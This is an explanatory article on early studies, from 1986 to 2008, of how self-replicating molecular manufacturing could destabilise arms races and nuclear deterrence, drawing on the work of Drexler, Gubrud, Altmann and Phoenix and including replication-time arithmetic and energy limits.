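# Early nanotechnology security studies on molecular manufacturing and nuclear stability

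## What are molecular manufacturing and nuclear stability?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building objects with programmable machines that would place atoms or molecules in exact positions. Two devices are central to the proposal. An assembler would be a programmable molecular machine that builds structures, including copies of itself. A nanofactory would be an appliance, perhaps small enough for a table, containing a huge number of molecular fabricators. Neither device exists, and scientists still disagree about whether either could.

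From 1986 onward, a small group of engineers, physicists and policy writers studied how molecular manufacturing might affect war. Several concluded that states with molecular factories could fall into an extremely fast arms race, and that nuclear weapons might stop deterring attack. Their argument combines an engineering proposal with Cold War strategic theory, and few readers are familiar with both.

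### From mechanosynthesis to the nanofactory

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet in the right way. A chemist can set the temperature and the mixture but cannot control individual encounters. In mechanosynthesis, a tool carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and presses it into place so that a bond forms there. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed this in a 1981 paper, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Heat keeps atoms vibrating, which could make a tool miss its target, but Drexler argued that in typical structures the vibration covers only a modest fraction of the distance between neighbouring atoms, so a tool could still reach the right one.

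The basic operation now works in the laboratory, a few atoms at a time. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, carried it out at four degrees above absolute zero for the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. They stood tall molecules on a silicon surface, each with two carbon atoms at its tip under a protective iodine atom. On a facing silicon chip, they knocked off two hydrogen atoms to open a reactive site. Then they stripped the iodine from one molecule, lined it up under the site, set the voltage to zero and brought the surfaces together, a little deeper on each try. When the surfaces separated, the carbon pair stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts. With nine such transfers, they built an X of 18 carbon atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper by Blue, Morin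 and colleagues (2026), describes the opposite operation, removing about ten silicon atoms from a surface one after another.

An assembler is a long way from this. Drexler's 1992 design for a single robot arm, about 100 nanometres long (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), has about four million atoms, not counting a base, controls or a power supply. Freitas and Merkle liken the assembler to an industrial robot and to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids one by one into a protein. A ribosome forms only one kind of bond, while an assembler could in principle form several by changing its tool tip. Drexler made large claims for such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the popular book that brought the idea to a wide public, but he also wrote that they would not be able to build everything that could exist.

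An assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, so with a suitable program, raw materials and energy, it could build another assembler. Drexler imagined a molecular tape to hold the instructions and a reader to turn them into arm movements. In the passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, the machine copies the reader and the tape along with the arm. Each new machine can then build others, so capacity doubles with every round, whereas a car plant's output stays roughly steady. Ten rounds turn one machine into 1,024, and twenty into more than a million. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann described the plan as having two phases, in which the assemblers would first multiply and then, once there were enough of them, make the intended goods.

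A system's replication time is how long it takes to copy itself, which determines how quickly production capacity can grow. Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, envisaged production systems that double in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, according to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell. That figure is a design calculation. Nobody has measured an assembler's replication time because no assembler exists.

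Phoenix (2003) calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a single fabricator adding a million atoms per second would take more than a billion years to make one gram of material. Making useful products therefore requires vast numbers of fabricators working in parallel and some way to join what they make. Drexler had already sketched a factory along these lines in *Nanosystems*. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, the factory would take in small organic molecules, pass them through ten stages of progressively larger machinery, and deliver about a kilogram of finished product after roughly an hour.

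Chris Phoenix, research director of a small think tank called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), laid out the idea in more detail. In his design, each fabricator makes one block 200 nanometres across. Machinery joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, then repeats the process with the larger blocks. After about eighteen rounds, the blocks are five centimetres wide. A factory one metre across would hold roughly 10<sup>17</sup> fabricators and deliver eight of these blocks per cycle, with each cycle lasting some hours. It could also build another nanofactory, so whole factories could double in number just as single assemblers could. Phoenix acknowledged that the design assumes a working fabricator. The paper covers transport, joining, power and control, but not the chemistry.

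"Molecular nanotechnology" and "atomically precise manufacturing" usually mean the same thing as molecular manufacturing. GiveWell, however, used "molecular nanotechnology" only for the earlier concept of small, mobile assemblers and "atomically precise manufacturing" for the factory version, which Drexler considered better supported.

### The difference from ordinary nanotechnology

Most of what companies and governments call nanotechnology does not involve assemblers. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme dating from 2000, defines the field as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition covers anything that depends on structures that small, however it is made. Altmann ordered the field's products by complexity, from nanoparticle powders for paint and sunscreen, through hard diamond coatings, layered magnetic storage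 and scaled-down microelectronics, to the self-replicating robot.

Several of the simpler items, including disk-drive heads, catalysts and cosmetics, were already on sale when he wrote. Their makers use processes that handle atoms in enormous batches, which Drexler calls "bulk technology" in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of the 1986 book. He calls control over individual atoms and molecules "molecular technology". A sunscreen with very small particles is an example of bulk technology, because no machine placed its particles individually.

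Public money went overwhelmingly to ordinary nanotechnology. According to figures Altmann collected, governments in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the rest of the world each spent $700–800 million on nanotechnology in the broad sense in 2003. GiveWell found that the American programme had a budget above $1.5 billion for 2015 and that nobody was running a focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) notes that the prospect of such manufacturing was central to establishing nanotechnology as a research topic, and that the field's scientists later played it down in favour of more achievable goals. In December 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still called the nanofactory a long-term goal. A large nanotechnology budget is therefore poor evidence that anyone is close to an assembler, and warnings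 about self-copying weapons factories do not apply to ordinary nanotechnology products such as sunscreen.

### Deterrence and its two kinds of stability

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other as a functioning society, even after being attacked first. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes the American side of it. The document summarizes the views of Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, who wanted a "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy an attacker and judged that American forces had it even after a surprise Soviet strike.

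Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. It depends less on how many weapons a state owns than on how many would survive the attack. A strike might destroy all of a thousand missiles at known, unprotected sites, while a few submarines that nobody could find would survive. This is why Cold War strategists thought of missile submarines as a stabilising force.

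The main threat to that capability is counterforce, an attack on an opponent's weapons rather than its cities. In *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech*, given at the University of Michigan, McNamara (1962) said that the principal target in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces, not its civilians. The idea has moral appeal, but weapons that can destroy missiles and bombers in retaliation can also destroy them in a first strike, and an opponent cannot know which use its rival intends. McNamara also said that small forces, if vulnerable on the ground or in the air, would probably fail even to deter. He soon played down the "no cities" idea and turned to assured destruction.

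Strategists later split the stability of such a standoff into two parts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the New START arms treaty talks, said that strategic stability in its narrowest sense means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). Other people use the term far more loosely, but a chapter in PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still takes the narrow sense as its baseline.

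In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), the physicist Mark Gubrud applied the same two ideas to molecular manufacturing. He wrote that an arms race is unstable if a state has reason to think that surging ahead will bring a significant advantage. It is stable if a rival would match the effort and being slightly behind does little harm. A crisis, he wrote, is unstable if the side that moves first, whether by mobilising, seizing ground or attacking, gains a significant advantage in the fighting that follows.

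Missile defence shows how equipment that looks purely protective can set off an unstable arms race. Suppose one side builds interceptors that could stop retaliation by whatever missiles survived a first strike. The other side can no longer count on its second strike, so it builds more missiles, and the first side answers with more interceptors. At the Glassboro summit in New Jersey in June 1967, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising; the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Five years later the two governments agreed to limit such systems in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its preamble, which Russia in Global Affairs quotes, links those limits to curbing the race in offensive arms and lowering the risk of nuclear war.

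The standard illustration of crisis stability is the arrival of intercontinental missiles at the end of the 1950s. Bombers had taken hours to reach their targets, but missiles cut the warning to minutes. Gubrud recounts that planners had to assume an attack on air and missile bases might destroy all the bombers and missiles there before they left the ground. A government in that position has a reason to fire early even if it would much rather not fight, because it could lose the ability to fight by waiting. Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 threatened to shorten the warning time further. Gubrud says this is why Washington was willing to confront Moscow directly over them, and why their removal came in exchange for the withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey.

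Either kind of stability can exist without the other. Rivals with well-hidden submarines may keep buying weapons for decades without either being tempted to strike. Two states with a few exposed missiles each may build nothing new for years and still be in serious danger in a crisis.

### The main texts, 1986 to 2008

Four names besides Drexler's recur in this literature. Gubrud worked at the University of Maryland, Altmann worked at the University of Dortmund, and Phoenix and Mike Treder founded CRN.

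- **1986:** Drexler, *Engines of Creation*.
- **1992:** Drexler, *Nanosystems*.
- **1995:** Nelson and Shipbaugh, *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a report from the RAND research institute.
- **1997:** Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology.
- **2002:** Altmann and Gubrud, *Risks from Military Uses of Nanotechnology*; Sean Howard, *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*.
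- **2003:** Phoenix, *Molecular Manufacturing*, in the *Public Interest Report* of the Federation of American Scientists.
- **2004:** Altmann, *Military Uses of Nanotechnology*, in the journal *Security Dialogue*.
- **2005:** Altmann, *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*; Treder, *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*.
- **2006:** Altmann, *Military Nanotechnology*, the full-length book; Thomas Vandermolen, *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, in the US Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal*.
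- **2008:** Phoenix and Treder, *Nanotechnology as Global Catastrophic Risk*, a chapter in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković as editors.

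## Who first linked molecular manufacturing to war between great powers?

The fear that self-copying machines might get out of control is much older than nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle trace it through every decade from the 1910s onward. They quote Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), in which automatic factories have divided up the planet and send search teams to bring back the last scraps of raw material.

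Drexler took up this fear in *Engines of Creation* (1986). According to Freitas and Merkle, the book was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. Drexler also argued that governments would want such machines as weapons, and the literature on molecular manufacturing and war starts with that claim.

### Why Drexler feared states more than accidents

In Chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler first described a possible accident in which artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This "gray goo problem" became the book's most famous idea, but Drexler thought careful engineers could avoid it. They could do the early work in tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. They could release only assemblers with limited abilities, and add backup components so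 that a single fault could not cause a disaster.

Such precautions do not stop a government from building a dangerous replicator on purpose. Drexler expected the first state with assemblers to be able to expand its forces enormously and quickly. He thought it might also wage a kind of germ warfare with programmable "germs". Comparing replicators with nuclear weapons, he wrote that devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of special hardware and rare isotopes, while a replicator could start from a speck of ordinary elements. He added that bombs can only blast things, whereas molecular machines and AI systems could be used to infiltrate, seize and govern a territory.

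A government gains little by conquering ruins, which is partly why nuclear weapons are hard to use for anything except deterrence. If a weapon let a strong state capture a country intact, that state would have more to gain from starting a war and would be harder to deter.

Drexler also worried about what governments would do at home. He argued that states have always needed people as workers, which has given even brutal rulers a reason to keep most of them alive. Totalitarian states still killed millions in the twentieth century, and once machines do the work, rulers lose even that reason for restraint. This argument rests on history rather than engineering, and it would apply to any technology that replaced most human labour.

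### Active shields

In chapter 12, "Strategies and Survival", Drexler considered stopping the research and rejected the idea. A country that stopped alone would leave the research to others, and he did not think anyone could verify a worldwide ban. He wanted the democracies to stay ahead, cooperate with one another, and build defences he called active shields.

An active shield is an automated system meant to protect without threatening anyone. A shield against dangerous replicators would consist of nanomachines that work somewhat like white blood cells. Drexler also worked through an example of a shield against nuclear missiles, which did not require assemblers. He wrote that ordinary missile defences in space alarm an opponent because weapons that can destroy missiles can also destroy the opponent's own defences, or stop it from putting any into space.

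Drexler's remedy was to automate the decision to fire instead of leaving it to the generals. The system would detect a mass launch, classify it as an attempted first strike and shoot at the missiles, whichever side had launched them. Because it would fire only at large flights of missiles, nobody could use it to enforce a blockade. He compared it to a sea or mountain range that partly protects the countries on both sides. Other governments could inspect the key designs, components and production steps, or help build the system.

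This partly answers McNamara's objection to missile defence, since a shield that covers both sides would not leave one of them exposed to a first strike. But each side would have to believe that the builders had left no hidden way to let their own missiles through. The shield would also weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation. States would then depend more on their other weapons, and according to Drexler, the first state with assemblers could be far ahead in those. He concluded that traditional arms control, based on negotiated and verifiable limits, could not cope with nanotechnology.

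### The strategists' scenario of 1991

Drexler returned to the subject with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit in another popular book, *Unbounding the Future* (1991). Chapter 13, *Policy and Prospects*, is available online from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler and Peterson helped found. The chapter contains four scenarios, which the authors offered as possible worlds, not predictions.

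One of them describes an arms race. Japan, isolated by trade disputes, builds the first molecular manipulator in a government-funded laboratory that has invited no foreign researchers. It keeps its methods secret. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler that works on somewhat different principles, and the United States follows a year later with money from the Department of Defense. The three countries have been at peace for years as formal or informal allies, and none seems particularly hostile. But they no longer have a common enemy, and trade quarrels have weakened their cooperation.

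In the scenario, strategists then work through nanotechnology wars in thought, in journals and on computers, and the results alarm them. They keep finding ways for a technologically superior power to make "a safe, preemptive move" against all its opponents, with or without killing anyone. Defences against such a move seem possible in principle, but it seems they could not be ready in time. Defending against older weapons looks much easier, and a country with far better technology, able to build military equipment at a thousandth of the cost, might even manage a leak-proof missile shield. The scenario ends during an accelerating arms race, with each power quietly aiming to strike first and negotiators struggling to keep up.

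Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit described both a successful first strike and a missile shield but did not combine them into an argument about second-strike capability. They also did not describe any of the winning moves, so the only support for the claim that an attack could be safe is the judgment of imaginary strategists.

Their explanation of how the race starts is more convincing. Military planners have to prepare for what other states could do, whatever those states intend, and secrecy makes this hard to know. Allies with nothing worth fighting over can end up in an arms race for this reason alone.

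In the most hopeful scenario, the technology is much the same but the politics are better. Research groups publish their results, and it hardly matters who builds the first assembler. Classified programmes exist, but they fall behind because secrecy slows communication among their researchers. Scientists from different democracies work together, which automatically lets them inspect one another's progress, while export controls inherited from the Cold War keep critical technology away from dictators. The claim that secret programmes will fall behind is the weak point, since the Manhattan Project was secret and produced the first atomic bomb.

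The work also described an imagined attempt at suppression. Public alarm leads the democracies to pass laws against nanotechnology, but no government can be sure that the others are obeying, so several start secret programmes, and small extremist groups join in. Eventually, destructive change comes from somewhere beyond democratic control. The work cited nuclear weapons as an example of how hard it is to contain a weapons technology. They spread from one country to two in 49 months and to three more in the next fifteen years, although each bomb needed large quantities of exotic materials.

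### Admiral Jeremiah's speech

David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, supported the idea in a 1995 speech at the fourth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American armed forces. The article *Nano-tech* quotes him as saying that military applications of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the world balance of power radically. It also quotes his warning that uninformed policymakers might restrict the technology in a way that held back useful commercial work while allowing those outside the rules to gain "an irrevocable advantage".

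The second remark is close to the suppression scenario of 1991, but "irrevocable" is much stronger than the nuclear precedent supports. According to *Policy and Prospects*, the first nuclear power had the bomb to itself for only about four years. A lead in molecular manufacturing would last only if the leader used it to stop its rivals from catching up, or if the leader's production kept growing faster than theirs. Self-copying factories might make either possible. In the remarks that *Nano-tech* quotes, Jeremiah asserted the advantage without explaining how it would come about.

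The speech is also weak evidence that the military as a whole was interested. The Pentagon was certainly thinking about new kinds of warfare. In late 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the secretary of defense set up a project on the "revolution in military affairs", the Pentagon's term for a fundamental change in how wars are fought. A Pentagon memorandum counted three such revolutions in the twentieth century:

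- **1917 to 1939:** engines, armour, better aircraft, radio and radar, which led to the blitzkrieg, carrier warfare and strategic bombing.
- **The 1950s:** nuclear weapons, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles and advances in electronics.
- **From the 1970s:** a revolution that was still under way.

Gubrud complained in the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security* that the implications of assemblers went far beyond the revolution the Pentagon had in mind. Jeremiah clearly took molecular manufacturing seriously, but he had left office and was speaking to a conference of people who already did.

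### Drexler's later warnings

Drexler was still making the military case in the 2000s, when he was in a public dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley over whether assemblers could work at all. A blog post, *National Nanotechnology 'Disarmament' Initiative* (March 2004), reports that an official of the National Nanotechnology Initiative had tried to have Drexler uninvited from a conference at the University of South Carolina. The post includes a statement in which Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing would change warfare more than the move from hand-made spears to mass-produced guns had done. He argued that terrorists could not conquer or destroy the United States, given its military superiority at the time. He thought the real danger was that the Initiative opposed both research on molecular manufacturing and open discussion of it, which put the country on a path to "unilateral disarmament".

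Drexler still worried most about rival states in 2004. But he had urged the democracies to develop the technology together in 1986 and 1991, and now he was warning one country not to fall behind. Fear of falling behind is much of what drives the arms race in *Unbounding the Future*. His complaint about the lack of open discussion still fits the earlier books, where openness was part of the remedy.

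A few years later, Drexler spoke to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists. In *The stealth threat*, Siegel (2007) asked him about nanotechnology's potential to create a "miniature arms race", how scientists and industry could prevent the misuse of manufacturing processes, and which threats the public should focus on. The title and the phrase "miniature arms race" draw attention to small, hard-to-detect weapons. In 1991, Drexler and his co-authors had put more weight on cheap production and a large technological lead.

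### What the nuclear argument still lacked

By the end of 1995, the idea that molecular manufacturing could upset the balance of power was well established among the technology's advocates. They had described very rapid arming, weapons that could take territory without destroying it, a safe first strike and a missile shield. Nobody had yet shown in detail how a state with all these capabilities would escape nuclear retaliation.

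That requirement is hard to meet, because an attacker would have to find the submarines at sea or stop every missile they launched, and also deal with bombers and with warheads that arrived by ship or truck. If the other side could still launch a thousand warheads, even a shield that stopped 99 percent of them would let ten through. The prospect of losing ten cities might deter almost any government, however cheaply it could make weapons.

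Most of this early writing also concerned a state with a clear lead, whose weaker rivals would face defeat or submission and might be able to do little about it. Cold War thinking about stability had dealt mainly with two powers of similar strength. The 1991 scenario comes closest to that situation, since several powers are racing one another. But it does not separate the pressure to build quickly from the pressure to attack, so a reader cannot tell whether slowing the build-up would make a crisis less dangerous.

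Gubrud cited *Engines of Creation* in 1997, but he started from the case that Drexler had left largely unexamined, a confrontation between rough equals.

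## Why would self-replicating factories make an arms race unstable?

Gubrud wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* after the Cold War, when by his account the United States was spending nearly as much on its armed forces as the rest of the world combined. Pentagon planners were writing about "full spectrum dominance" and wondering whether a "peer competitor" might appear between 2005 and 2025. Gubrud thought they had drawn the wrong lesson from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no allies, few resources of its own and technology a generation behind, so its defeat did not show how the same American weapons would perform against an equal.

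Gubrud argued that in a confrontation between equals, self-copying factories, or any fully automated military production, would push each rival to start building weapons before the other did. The new weapons would then fill the oceans and near-Earth space, so close together that whoever fired first would have a large advantage, which would add pressure to attack. He considered only the military logic and set aside the fear of nuclear retaliation, which might hold both sides back.

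### Why the rivals would be roughly equal

In 1997 nobody was close to building an assembler, and Gubrud expected a race to begin only when an assembler seemed about five years away. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to lead, with Russia, China, India and Israel joining in. He argued that the cost of building an assembler rises steeply the sooner a country wants it, so a government could spend enormous sums and still lead countries that spent far less by only a few years. The leader would have those years to decide whether to stop its rivals by force, but Gubrud doubted that elected politicians would dare attack a large nuclear power that had not provoked them.

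The first half of this argument fits the short-lived American monopoly on the atomic bomb, but the second half is a guess about the leading country's character and is less reassuring if that country is a dictatorship.

Gubrud had two reasons for thinking that equally matched states would not leave one another alone. First, once a state could multiply its arsenal many times over at little cost, only deliberate restraint would stop it from doing so, and he did not expect a huge gap between what states could build and what they had built to last long. Second, states would have more to quarrel about. Local production would replace much of the world trade that gives countries a shared interest in order. The same machines would also make it possible to mine and build in the deep sea, Antarctica and space, where ownership is unsettled. He thought ownership of these places was the issue most likely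 to turn even friendly democracies against each other.

### The arithmetic of copying

Gubrud supposed that a replicating system might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. The first machines would multiply until they ran short of materials or energy, then build a second set of more specialised machines, which would make the weapons. He thought the whole process could take as little as a day.

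A stock of machines that doubles every *T* hours grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> in *t* hours. A state that starts with one kilogram of replicators would need about 40 doublings to reach 10<sup>12</sup> kilograms, or a billion tonnes. This would take ten hours if the stock doubled every fifteen minutes, or 40 days if it doubled once a day.

A rival that starts late falls behind by a fixed ratio set by the number of doublings it missed. If the machines double every fifteen minutes, a rival that starts an hour late misses four doublings, so the leader has sixteen times as many machines. Gubrud wrote that each missed doubling would mean roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces, and that even a few-to-one lead might be enough to guarantee the success of a surprise attack. If three to one is enough, a government has about 24 minutes to notice that its rival has started and to start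 its own machines.

The size of the initial stock matters in the same way. Starting with sixteen kilograms instead of one saves an hour. A country whose civilian industry already ran a million tonnes of nanofactories would start 30 doublings ahead and need only two and a half more hours.

Copying speed matters more than either, because its effect compounds. If both sides start together with equal stocks, and one side's machines copy themselves in fifteen minutes while the other's take twenty, then after ten hours the faster side has doubled its stock 40 times and the slower side 30 times. The faster side then has about a thousand times as many machines. Gubrud thought it unrealistic to expect the two sides' technology to match exactly. A state that knew its machines were slower might start early and in secret, and then feel compelled to use its lead before it disappeared. An established power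 that saw a newcomer building faster might attack for the same reason.

### How long a lead lasts

The leader cannot keep doubling forever. Suppose each side has only enough material and energy to build a billion tonnes, and the second side starts an hour late. After five hours, the leader has about 1,000 tonnes and the laggard has 66. After ten hours, the leader reaches a billion tonnes and stops growing, while the laggard has about 69 million. The laggard keeps doubling, so the leader's sixteen-to-one advantage disappears over the next hour.

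A lead is therefore useful only if the leader can act on it in time. For much of those eleven hours, the leader would have little new weaponry to use. A thousand tonnes is about a hundredth of the weight of a large aircraft carrier, and existing armed forces would still matter a great deal unless the new weapons were vastly better for their weight. The leader passes 100,000 tonnes after about six hours and forty minutes, which leaves a little over four hours in which it has both a large new force and a clear advantage.

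A factory also produces no weapons while it is copying itself. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* calculates when it should switch from copying to production. If the machines can build their own mass in one generation, they finish a large job fastest by copying themselves until they weigh about 69 percent as much as the product, then all switching to making it. The second phase lasts about 1.4 generations, or some 22 minutes at Gubrud's replication speed. A leading state that planned to attack inside the window would have to switch earlier than one that only wanted the largest possible arsenal, so it would have fewer weapons.

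Gubrud recognized that growth would stop at a resource limit, perhaps within hours, but he thought the race would continue. Each side would keep redesigning its forces and try to take more material from the oceans and space, unless the two had already agreed how to divide them. This is the best answer to the objection that the trailing side would soon catch up. An hour's lead disappears if both sides have the same fixed resource limit, but it could become permanent if the leader uses that hour to occupy the seabed or the most useful orbits and keeps the other side out.

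### What slower machines would change

The fastest known bacteria reproduce in about fifteen minutes, according to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). Phoenix considered a fifteen-minute production cycle for his nanofactory but thought it might be "overly aggressive". He assumed three hours instead, which he called "plausible, though not defensible", and the nanofactory would need three or four cycles to build a duplicate. A blogger writing as selenite0 thinks the basic design could work but would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not copy itself at anything like that speed.

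| Time per doubling | Basis | 40 doublings | Lead from a one-hour delay | Delay that gives a 16-to-1 lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Gubrud | 10 hours | 16 to 1 | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | Drexler's 1992 factory | 40 hours | 2 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | Phoenix's nanofactory, upper figure | 20 days | 1.06 to 1 | 2 days |
| 24 hours | Round number for comparison | 40 days | 1.03 to 1 | 4 days |
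| 28 hours | Hall's simplest replicator | 46 days | 1.03 to 1 | 4.6 days |

If the factories take half a day or more to double, an hour's delay hardly matters. A government could notice the other side's build-up, debate it overnight and still respond in time. It would have a strong reason to respond within days, much faster than states usually rearm, but the panic in Gubrud's version comes from the fifteen-minute doubling time.

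Larger nanofactories also take longer to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle, drawing on Hall's analysis, explain that in the standard layout, a nanofactory with a thousand times the mass takes ten times as long. A state could avoid this delay by running many small factories side by side, as long as it did not need to build anything very large in one piece.

Raw material is a weaker constraint. Freitas estimates that the atmosphere alone holds about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> kilograms of carbon, and a billion tonnes of diamond-like machinery would use about 0.2 percent of it. Scarcer elements could be more of a problem. He calculates that a shortage of sulphur might slow some designs by a factor of up to 41 if the machines had to gather it from their surroundings. A government that planned ahead could stockpile sulphur or choose a design that needs less.

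Energy is a much harder limit. Phoenix estimated that his factory would use about 140 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product, so a billion tonnes would take 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the world's energy use in 1998 at about 12 trillion watts, and at that rate supplying the energy would take sixteen months. In Gubrud's timetable, the last doubling produces half of the total in the final fifteen minutes. That would require more than one and a half times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, so Phoenix's machines could not keep to the timetable all the way to a billion tonnes.

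In practice, exponential growth would stop much earlier. Even a state that controlled all the energy the world used in 1998 could keep up fifteen-minute doublings for only a little over six hours. It would then have about 30,000 tonnes and would add 24 tonnes a second from then on. Its rival would reach the same rate an hour later. The gap would then stay at about one hour's output while both stockpiles grew, so the ratio of the leader's stockpile to the rival's would keep shrinking.

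Either state could use its factories to build power stations. Phoenix estimated that a lightweight solar collector would recover the energy spent on making it in only a few days. A state that had run out of power could therefore double its capacity every few days, and starting an hour late would leave it about one percent behind. Based on his figures for desert sunlight, matching the world's 1998 energy use would take roughly 48,000 square miles of collectors, about the area of Greece, which satellites would almost certainly detect.

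Better chemistry would relax this limit. Drexler thought that molecular manufacturing might, in theory, use as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, 5,000 times less than Phoenix assumed, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. First attempts would probably use more energy than Phoenix assumed. Freitas and Merkle calculated that their own first-generation assembler would use about 4,000 to 15,000 megajoules per kilogram, or roughly 8 to 30 times Phoenix's figure.

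All that energy ends up as heat. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas took about 10<sup>15</sup> watts as a generous limit on the heat that human machinery could release on Earth. He concluded that only about 10<sup>11</sup> kilograms of nanomachines could run continuously, a tenth of the billion tonnes in the example. Unfired weapons would not count towards that total. The limit also applies to steady operation, so a frightened government might exceed it for a few days. Even within the limit, Phoenix's factories could produce a billion tonnes in about six days if they had enough power. Heat and energy constraints lengthen Gubrud's estimate from hours to days or months, but they do not rule out a very fast build-up.

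Design may take longest of all. Hall's simplest replicator, a single arm that follows broadcast instructions, would need 69 days of copying before its descendants could place 10<sup>20</sup> atoms, or about two milligrams of carbon, a second. If the simple machines instead copied themselves for seventeen generations and then built one much more complex and faster system, the whole process would take about 21 and a half days. With a long series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the last and twice as fast, it would take about a week and a half, however many designs the series contained. But all the designs would have to be ready at the start, so Hall concluded that the pace would depend on design time rather than construction time.

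This moves the arms race to the years before any factory starts copying itself. A state could hold finished designs for weapons it had never built, which the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security* calls "virtual" arsenals. The designs would be computer files, which rivals could not count in satellite photographs as Cold War governments counted missile silos. A government that could not tell whether its rival's machines double in fifteen minutes or a day would have to plan for fifteen minutes. Secrecy could therefore bring back some of the pressure that slow production removes.

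Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* quotes the futurist Michael Anissimov, who thought early nanofactories would probably have weaknesses such as inflexible chemistry, heavy electricity use and a limited range of designs. He still predicted that their numbers would grow almost exponentially unless serious restrictions prevented it.

### Why forces in the same space favour the attacker

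The second half of Gubrud's argument depends on how many weapons exist and how close together they are, not on how fast the factories work, so it would apply just as well if the build-up took ten years.

Rival armies on land usually face each other across a line, but at sea and in orbit their forces mix throughout the same space. During the Cold War this had both good and bad effects. The sea hid missile submarines, but surface ships followed one another at close range and might have started a war by shooting first. Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to remove the good effect, because swarms of tiny sensors would find anything as large as a Trident missile submarine. He also expected small armed machines to fill the sea, putting enemies in contact throughout it.

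A rough estimate of how crowded the oceans could become starts with their mass, which Freitas gives as 1.36 × 10<sup>21</sup> kilograms. If each side made its billion tonnes into one-kilogram devices and spread them evenly through the water, every cube of water about 110 metres across would contain one device from each side. With one-gram devices, the cube would be about 11 metres across.

Gubrud then described a surprise attack in which the attacker sends its devices a coded order, shortly beforehand, to fire at the same instant. The victim has no distant outpost that would be hit first and could warn the rest, so its devices have only as long to react as the nearest enemy's weapon takes to reach them. The attacker's order arrives before the battle starts, but any order to fire back has to travel during it, at the speed of light or slower.

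Gubrud connected the two kinds of instability by arguing that fear of falling behind drives the build-up, and that the build-up increases the reward for striking first, even when the two sides have identical forces. The reward grows because each new weapon reduces the average distance between enemies, and therefore the time available to respond.

The size of that reward depends on details he did not work out. In the 110-metre case, a weapon travelling at 100 metres a second would take about a second to arrive, which is long enough for a machine to fire back but too short for a human commander to decide. A command computer 3,000 kilometres away could exchange messages with the device in a fiftieth of a second over a perfect light-speed link. But seawater blocks most radio and absorbs light within a few hundred metres at best, and sound would take more than half an hour each way. The victim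 would probably have to let each device fire without waiting for orders.

If automatic retaliation worked, an attacker might lose as much as it destroyed and gain nothing by going first, which is what Gubrud meant by a stable crisis. But it would require an enormous number of machines ready to start a war without human approval, and one of them might mistake a collision with a whale for an attack. Gubrud wrote that in such a tense confrontation "a war would find a way to start itself", and automatic retaliation is one obvious way that could happen.

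Gubrud thought his logic applied even more strongly in orbit, where some weapons might use beams that travel at or near the speed of light. A laser pulse arrives at the same time as the first sign that it was fired, so the target has no time to react, whatever the distance.

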